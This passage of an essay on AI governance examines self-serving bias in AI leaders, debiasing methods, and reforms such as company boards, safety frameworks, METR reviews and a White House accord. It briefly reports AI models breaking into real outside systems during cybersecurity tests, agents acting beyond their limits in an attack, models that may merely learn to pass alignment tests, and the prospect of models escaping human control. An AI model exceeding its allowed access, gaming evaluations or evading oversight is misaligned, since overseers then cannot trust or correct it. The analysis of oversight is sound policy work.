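The successful instruction also included a warning and the likely direction of each side's error. Some students may simply have adjusted their figures to compensate. Since warnings had failed before, the listing probably accounted for much of the effect, but the experiment did not test it separately.

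The failed warning fits Lu and colleagues' last experiment better than their first. Their teaching worked when it gave people a simple rule, to judge by fairness, and a case to which the rule plainly applied. It failed when every character had behaved badly and so the rule gave less guidance. In the lawsuit, knowing that a bias exists did not show the students what evidence they had overlooked, whereas listing weaknesses made them find it. Teaching people about self-interest therefore looks unreliable on its own, and giving them a specific task looks more promising.

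Business students arguing over somebody else's accident are in a very different situation from founders deciding whether to release an AI model. But *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reports the same bias outside the laboratory, in pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

In a field experiment reported in *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, Sadka, Seira and Woodruff tested an outside standard on real disputes in Mexico City's largest labour court. They gave the parties a personalised prediction of how their case would end. This doubled the settlement rate when the worker was there to receive the prediction, but had no effect when only the lawyer heard it. The lawyers may not have passed it on, or may have passed it on in a form that suited them. An AI company's board could face the same problem if it hears test results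 only through the executives who want to release the model.

### Other procedures

Listing one's weaknesses is a version of "considering the opposite", which has worked well against several biases. It worked in the capital punishment experiment that Lord, Lepper and Preston published in 1984 and that Kunda discussed. Babcock and colleagues cite other experiments in which writing down counterarguments reduced overconfidence, and explaining how events could have turned out differently made people less inclined to think they had known the result all along.

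Training can also reduce bias. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) reviews programmes in which people make a biased judgement, learn how biased it was and hear an expert explain the error. Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested such training in 2015, using computer games and videos. A single session with a game reduced bias by at least 32 percent immediately and at least 24 percent two or more months later. The videos reduced it by about 19 percent or more at both times.

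These are large effects for one session, and business students who had the training also did better on a case study designed to tempt them into confirming their first idea. But the games and videos mostly addressed errors such as anchoring, and the participants had nothing at stake. Mandel and colleagues found that cleverer people were less prone to anchoring but no less self-serving, so reducing one bias need not reduce the other. Axt and To report that financial incentives did not reduce discrimination in favour of attractive people, which suggests that paying people to be fair is not an easy substitute for training.

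Axt and To describe a hiring task in which committing to criteria in advance removed gender bias. Without that commitment, an employer can meet the candidates and then decide that the job requires whatever the preferred one has. Trial registration works on the same principle.

Many organisations appoint a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the plan whatever they think of it. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters. Groups that faced a sincere dissenter produced more and better ideas. A devil's advocate tended to prompt thoughts that supported the group's original position, perhaps because nobody has to persuade a colleague who is only playing a part. An AI company might therefore gain more from protecting an employee who really opposes a release than from asking a supporter to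 argue against it.

Teams can also imagine, before they start, that their plan has already failed, and write down why. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised this exercise as the "premortem", has often said research shows that it makes people 30 percent better at identifying the causes of an outcome. The original 1989 experiments measured the explanations people gave for hypothetical events, so they could not show whether those explanations were correct. A later test by Klein and colleagues found that a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan more than ordinary criticism did. That would help an overconfident team but also make a team with a good plan less sure of it.

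### Applying the conditions to a release decision

Suppose an AI company finishes training a model in June and hopes to sell it in October. In September, after the company has announced the date, the chief executive presents a safety report to the board. The directors own shares, and everybody knows they want the release. This review fails the two conditions that Tetlock and colleagues tested, because the chief executive has already taken a public position and knows what the audience hopes to hear. The report will probably be a thorough, well-written case for releasing the model in October.

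The board would do better to hold the same meeting in June, before any tests. It could ask the chief executive to predict the results and say which ones would justify a delay. Nobody would have a launch date to defend yet, though the chief executive would still be committed to the company and its general view of the danger.

An audience with unknown views is harder to find because the field is small and many of its experts have said publicly how worried they are. The company could draw its reviewers by lot from a pool that includes both optimists and pessimists, and name them only after the executives have written their assessment. The executives would then have to prepare for both kinds of critic. They would also have to accept the pool as legitimate, and they might not if it included people who want to shut the company down. But if the pool excluded such people, the executives could roughly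 predict the reviewers' views.

The reviewers' own incentives affect which mistakes they make. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of analysts judging whether a country is secretly building nuclear weapons. The analysts cannot avoid errors when the evidence is ambiguous, but the pressure on them influences whether they miss real threats or raise false alarms.

A safety test for AI models would have the same problem. Suppose safe models score 0 on average and dangerous ones score 2, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A reviewer who blocks every model that scores above 1 will stop 16 percent of the safe models and let through 16 percent of the dangerous ones. If the reviewer's manager complains only about delays, the reviewer may raise the limit to 2, which stops only about 2 percent of the safe models but lets through half of the dangerous ones. A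 regulator who punishes only disasters could push the limit down to 0, with the opposite result. Neither change makes the reviewer better at telling safe models from dangerous ones.

The effect of accountability also depends on whether reviewers judge people's methods or their results. Tetlock and Mellers warn that process accountability can decay into ritual, with people working to convince their superiors that they were rigorous. An AI company could complete every test on a list without asking whether the list covered the danger. Outcome accountability guards against this because a failed prediction is hard to disguise with good paperwork.

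But people can manipulate outcomes too. Managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year, delivered steady growth by changing the dates of shipments and paying early for services. Executives whose forecasts are scored could raise their score by adding easy questions. Someone who gets 6 of 10 hard questions right, along with 99 percent of 90 easy ones, scores about 95 percent overall. The reviewers therefore need to choose the questions. They should also remember that a correct warning can look wrong later if the company acted on it and prevented the harm.

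The lawsuit experiments suggest two easier additions. The chief executive could list the strongest reasons against releasing the model before predicting the test results. Some of the staff who interpret those results could also do so without knowing which company's model produced them, just as some students in the experiments read the evidence before learning which side they were on. The founders can't do this because they already know which company is theirs.

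Secrecy makes the list of weaknesses harder to combine with outside review. In the experiment, neither the opponent nor the judge saw the students' lists, so the students could be candid without hurting their case. A chief executive's list could appear in court after an accident, so the company's lawyers would probably want to soften it beforehand. Keeping the list private protects candour but leaves outsiders unable to tell whether anybody took the exercise seriously. As a compromise, the company could keep the list private but give reviewers the predictions that follow from it, to compare with the results.

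Other common measures would mostly improve how executives justify their decision. A seminar on bias would teach them to recognise it in their rivals rather than in themselves. An appointed devil's advocate might make them more confident. Public questions after the release would come too late to change the decision and would only make them defend it.

Even a good review of test results would leave out much of the decision. As the earlier worked example showed, a leader can judge the danger correctly and still build because they expect rivals to. Safety reports seldom include that forecast, but the same procedures could apply to it. Before training the next model, a chief executive could write down the best reasons to think that competitors would accept a pause, and what they would have to do in the next six months to prove the forecast wrong.

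## Whether reforms have constrained AI companies

Since 2023, AI companies and governments have tried several ways of checking leaders' judgement: boards with unusual powers, published safety rules, outside reviewers, voluntary delays and an accord with the White House. For a reform to correct distorted judgement, someone other than the leader must judge the danger, and someone must be able to stop the work. The best evidence that a reform works would be a case where it stopped leaders from doing something they wanted to do.

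### OpenAI's board and the return of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors formally had the kind of authority that NASA's safety office never got. They governed the non-profit that controlled the company, and they had a duty to the non-profit's mission of benefiting humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

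Altman got his job back at OpenAI five days after the board dismissed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many of them had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. The board had the legal right to remove Altman but could not run the company without its staff, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

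The episode did not test whether a board could stop a dangerous model. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. But directors need reliable information from the chief executive to judge safety. Helen Toner, one of the four, said in 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.

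Sutskever, another of the four, testified in October 2025 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, and that much of his evidence came from another executive. He also thought the board was inexperienced and had rushed the process. His testimony suggests that the directors had serious grounds for concern but had not gathered enough first-hand evidence to persuade the employees.

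OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares in the new for-profit company and the right to appoint and remove its directors. The Foundation's safety committee can require the company to halt a release. The attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, made it a condition that directors ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety questions. These terms give a clearer power to stop the work than the old board had, but when OpenAI restructured, nearly the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and the company.

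OpenAI withheld a model over safety concerns in autumn 2026, according to a Bloomberg editorial that the Korea Times reprinted as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*. An outsider can't tell from this whether the committee overruled the executives or the executives decided themselves.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave some of this power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of outside trustees who own no shares in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. According to the blogger Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the trust also has a say in big advances in capability, along with the board and two senior executives.

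The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are more independent than many company directors, but Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. As at NASA, people who might lose from oversight can help decide how strong it is.

As far as the public record shows, Anthropic's trustees have never blocked a release or removed an executive. They may have agreed with every important decision, talked the leaders out of some decisions in private, or been reluctant to use their power. The company sold shares to the public in November 2026, so a trustee who wanted to halt a profitable product would now also face public shareholders.

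### How safety frameworks changed

An AI company with a safety framework is supposed to decide how it will handle dangerous models before it has a product to sell. The company names a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, chooses tests for it, and lists the safeguards it must have before it uses or releases a model with that ability.

These rules have sometimes affected what companies do. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with weapons. The burden of proof was on showing that the model had not crossed the threshold, as advocates of precaution want. The rule changed the conditions of the release but did not prevent it.

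A company can also break its own rule by accident. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in one of its automated filters, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It then revised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Presumably its leaders didn't know that a safeguard they relied on was partly missing, so their error came from incomplete information rather than motivated judgement.

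The most demanding promise was in Anthropic's 2023 policy, which committed the company to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Version 3, adopted in early 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer paused while others continued. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

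The argument may be correct, as the step from 0.30 to 0.28 in the earlier worked example showed. But Anthropic knew about its competitors when it made the promise, and Anthropic itself decided that the promise no longer made sense. Zvi calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because the company can change it at any time. This version lists what Anthropic will do on its own and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should have to do. Zvi points out that, by Anthropic's own reasoning, anything less than the second list would not be enough to keep people safe.

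Some of what replaced the promise could still be useful. Anthropic now publishes a report every three to six months on the risks its models pose, including risks it thinks rivals' models pose anyway. The August 2026 report ran to 186 pages. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it includes a case in which AI agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions, and another in which the company trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. A company that cared only about its image would probably have left these cases out.

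### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. If each model helps build the next one sooner, safety work has less time to keep up. Anthropic and an outside reviewer looked at much of the same evidence on this threshold and described it differently.

In spring 2026 METR, the independent testing group, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk from automated research was low. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR warned that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI would substantially accelerate research before it could do all of it. METR also distrusted staff surveys as a measure of that acceleration.

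Anthropic's next public report, in August, acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

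The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny, but the choice of words determines who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the estimate has a standard error of 0.3 (an invented figure). The chance that the true value is above 2 is then about 46 percent. A company could carry on under a rule that requires it to act once the evidence shows a factor above 2, but would have to stop under a rule that requires it to act unless the evidence rules that out. Anthropic's statement was literally true of its best estimate, but was also the more convenient description.

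The same August report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), lists a section on an "updated threshold" for automated research in its table of contents. An update can make a rule clearer or stricter, so this is not evidence that Anthropic loosened it. But a company that both sets the threshold and measures itself against it can have trouble convincing others of the result, as NASA did when it redefined what counted as a failed turbine blade.

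In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, saying that Anthropic's threshold of "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already (quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

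Five days later Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The timing suggests that METR's review may have hastened the statement. However, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish had posted on the day of METR's report that the company was already preparing its own analysis (reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Even if the review did hasten the statement, that would not show that it changed what Anthropic builds.

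### What METR could see and publish

No other outsider has publicly described examining Anthropic as closely as METR has. For the November assessment, METR spent about 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed employees. It found that the company's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Employees who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. The two figures measure different things, but the gap between them supports METR's earlier caution about relying on staff's own estimates.

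Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and list in general terms what was missing. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

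Keeping the evidence from competitors is a good reason for secrecy, but secrecy also suits Anthropic. A government inspector with security clearance could read the evidence without passing it to a competitor, so there is an alternative to publishing everything or letting the company decide.

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had a different problem, because it relied only on Anthropic's internal report and Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing and prompted only minor changes.

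Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

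METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk was low but disagreed about why, and the reasons matter more for the next decision. If models are safe because they are weak, each improvement makes them less safe, whereas good safeguards might also keep a more capable model safe. A headline saying that an independent reviewer had confirmed the low risk would have left out this disagreement.

### What outside review has changed

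Review has corrected some errors. In March 2026, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of a report on sabotage by AI, because Anthropic had revised the report between the two versions and METR expected the public report to change too. In May, METR (2026) did the same with its review of the report on automated research.

Preparing for review can also help. In July Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, it found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search that followed, of about 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious. The company had an incentive to find few incidents, but once it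 had to hand over the files, it looked harder and published what it found.

Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticised Anthropic for telling Congress that a misconfiguration explained those incidents better than misaligned goals did. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company later retreated from that claim. The tests had been misconfigured, since somebody had left them connected to the internet. But as with the shuttle's O-rings, the fault doesn't fully explain how the system behaved once it occurred.

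None of these corrections stopped a release. METR can't order a company to do anything. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has no authority Anthropic couldn't take away, has too few staff, and is too close to the people it reviews. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges points out that accounting rules would generally disqualify an auditor who had lived with or dated somebody at the client.

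Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR therefore doesn't depend on fees from the companies it evaluates, as auditors do, but it still needs those companies to invite it back. In the experiments with hired agents, changing how people were paid made little difference to their private estimates, so Gyges is right to worry about friendships as well as money. However, two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, METR published conclusions that embarrassed the company.

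Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't yet make structured, standard claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. They do report scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to pass those tests. Accountants have settled ways to check whether a company has the cash it says it has, but nobody has an equally settled way to check whether a model would try to escape human control.

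Some comparison between companies is already possible. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. METR said that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the report. Reviews like this make it harder for one company to choose a method that flatters it, as long as all the companies keep agreeing to take part.

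### The training delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

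The delay changed Anthropic's commercial plan, which is evidence against some critics' view that AI leaders never sacrifice anything. But Anthropic itself decided that the delay was needed, how long it should be and what would end it, and nobody made the company do something its leaders opposed.

The effect on the danger may also be small. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project (2026) modelled the six-week training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6 percent of its length. This low figure is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay and its rivals don't have to wait. The delay could still reduce the danger, since six weeks of better security could prevent a theft or an escape even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost as soon.

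The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would rise over time. The proposal addresses race pressure because a company would no longer have to stop alone.

Such an agreement needs a measurement that every company accepts. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it had eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Anyone with the same text and access to the model can repeat the calculation.

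Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing the company's figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous.

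Kaplan's objection is sound even though it comes from a competitor, and he offered data to support it. This exchange was more likely to change minds than most public debate about AI, because the two companies were discussing a narrow question with numbers both could examine. They had not reached an agreement by early December.

### The companies' case for voluntary measures

Companies defend voluntary measures partly by pointing to what they have sacrificed for them. When Calvin listed decisions that seemed to contradict Anthropic's warnings, Amodei answered with his own list, which Zvi reports. It included supporting SB 53 (a Californian safety law), delaying Mythos, filtering biological questions very aggressively, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and a dispute with the US defence department. Amodei acknowledged that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each one. Zvi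 accepts that they involved substantial sacrifices, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic's decision in several cases.

Another argument for voluntary testing is that companies can adapt faster than legislatures, changing a test within days of discovering that their models recognise it. McCandlish also argues, in defence of outside evaluators, that people with more access form a clearer picture, and a company will probably share more with a reviewer it trusts than with an official who could fine it. This is an advantage when nobody yet knows what a good test looks like.

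The Bloomberg editorial, written from outside the industry, argues that extinction is far from an expert consensus and that the recent incidents came mostly from engineering and oversight failures that companies already know how to fix. It therefore treats shared standards and outside audits as a proportionate start. But it also calls on Congress to require confidential reports of dangerous capabilities and to clarify who is liable for harm, so it does not present voluntary measures as sufficient.

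These arguments work best for a leader who judges the danger well but lacks good tests or cooperative rivals. Amodei's list shows that a leader will sometimes give up money for safety. It can't show how he would act if his interests distorted his view of whether a sacrifice was needed, because he would then see no reason to make one.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The accord has four layers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company should have internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors who receive the reports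 and make sure the problems are fixed.

The design follows much of the advice from other industries. It separates the people who build a model from those who check it, and it sends the auditor's findings to directors as well as executives. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described every major American lab's commitment to several layers of review as a significant step, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

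But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Kumari notes in *US AI accord*. Each company picks and hires its own auditor. This puts AI auditors in the same position as the accountants described earlier, who were more lenient when they imagined that the company had hired them.

The accord also creates no legal duty. Trump praised the companies' "self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). According to the accord's text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Amodei, who signed it, said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

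Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution criticises the accord for letting companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight (*Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, 2026). Even an honest auditor could then miss important risks. If a company asks only whether its filters block requests about weapons, the auditor may never examine whether its unreleased models are safe to use inside the company. Brookings receives donations from Google and Meta, two of the signatories, so Wheeler's criticism at least does not serve his institution's financial interest.

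The accord originally had no deadlines. Officials met the companies on 3 December and agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

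The accord doesn't say when the auditors must finish their work, and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. As of 6 December the accord had produced deadlines but no audits, so it was too early to say whether it would change any decision. It also doesn't say what should happen if an auditor finds a serious fault the week before a launch. The board committee must ensure that the company fixes the fault, but the company could release the model first.

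### Proposals for a standards body

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a US-led outside body to test advanced models, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by mid-September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before release.

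FINRA is a private organisation funded by the brokerage industry, but the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it. It can fine its members or expel them from the business, and a government agency supervises it. Compulsory membership would be more important for an AI body to copy than private funding.

OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that would require leading AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them. Musk has suggested that companies, including Chinese ones, test each other's models before release. Rivals would have the opposite bias from the developer's, since they gain when a competitor's product is late. They could find faults that a friendly auditor missed, but they could also raise false alarms or tacitly agree not to fail each other's models.

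Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without standards of measurement, a way to report failed tests to the right outsiders, and a rule that companies must fix the problems testers find. Otherwise, she warned, evaluation could become a "checkbox exercise".

The companies had made a related offer at the G7 summit in June to set standards jointly with governments. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer, provided that civil society also took part and governments could enforce the standards.

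Meta's Oversight Board shows how much a company can concede without giving up control. Suzanne Nossel, who has served on the board, drew lessons from it for AI in Just Security in September 2026. Meta created the board in 2020 to review its decisions about what people may post, and funds it through a trust so that managers can't easily cut its budget. Meta has promised to obey the board's rulings on individual posts, and the board has often overturned the company's decisions, which is more than any reviewer of an AI company can do.

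The board's recommendations on Meta's policies, however, are only advice. When Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and ended its American fact-checking programme in January 2025, the board complained that the company had acted hastily and outside its usual procedure. An AI company could give a similar body real power over small questions, such as whether a certain user should have access to a model, while its executives still decided whether to train the next one.

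### Lawsuits, laws and insurance

Courts and legislatures can act without a company's consent. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did in June. They allege that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI replies that it has industry-leading protections for young users. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July attack on Hugging Face, which the state calls a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026).

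The California case is more relevant to catastrophic risk because it concerns AI agents that acted outside their limits. Lawsuits begin only after the harm, but if this one succeeds, every company will have a reason to treat escapes during testing as expensive mistakes. Even before a verdict, the state may obtain internal documents that show what executives knew, just as Musk's lawsuit produced Sutskever's testimony.

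Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects certain employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger. The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million, which is little to companies with revenue in the tens of billions. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. The European Union, by contrast, has deferred parts of its AI Act, according to Brookings.

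A law that holds companies to their own commitments gives them a reason to commit to less. Calvin accuses Anthropic of being the first company to write a second, weaker framework for legal compliance alongside its main safety policy. He says the weaker framework contains nothing binding on how Anthropic uses models internally. He also objects to a leaked Anthropic draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law, though he accepts that it had good provisions.

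Whistleblower protection helps most when there is a clear danger to report. An employee can give a regulator a concealed test result, but it is harder to report that colleagues have grown used to alarming results. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in autumn 2026 and said that the companies were not being nearly careful enough. His main complaint, according to Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, was about culture rather than a particular rule or law.

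Fines and damages also stop working when the harm is greater than the company's wealth. Suppose a company with $100 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that would cost society $1 trillion. A $2 billion safety measure that halved that chance would save society $5 billion on average. But it would reduce the company's expected losses by only $0.5 billion, because the company can't lose more than it has, so a rational chief executive who cared only about profit would not buy it.

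*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes compulsory insurance as a remedy. An insurer that had to cover the damage would charge a careless company more, and could refuse cover until the company improved. The company would then pay for risk before an accident, and the insurer setting the price would lose money if it underestimated that risk. Trout thinks this would help most with catastrophic accidents, where he expects founders' overconfidence to be strongest. He would have a specialised insurer cover the few leading developers, and would bar companies from insuring themselves.

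Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he too has an interest in his conclusion, although the company did not fund his research. Insurers have sometimes failed at this job by underpricing policies to win customers or by rewarding paperwork. They would also need to price an accident that has never happened. No insurer expects to pay a claim after human extinction, so a premium could reflect the cost of a terrible cyberattack but not the worst outcome AI leaders have warned about.
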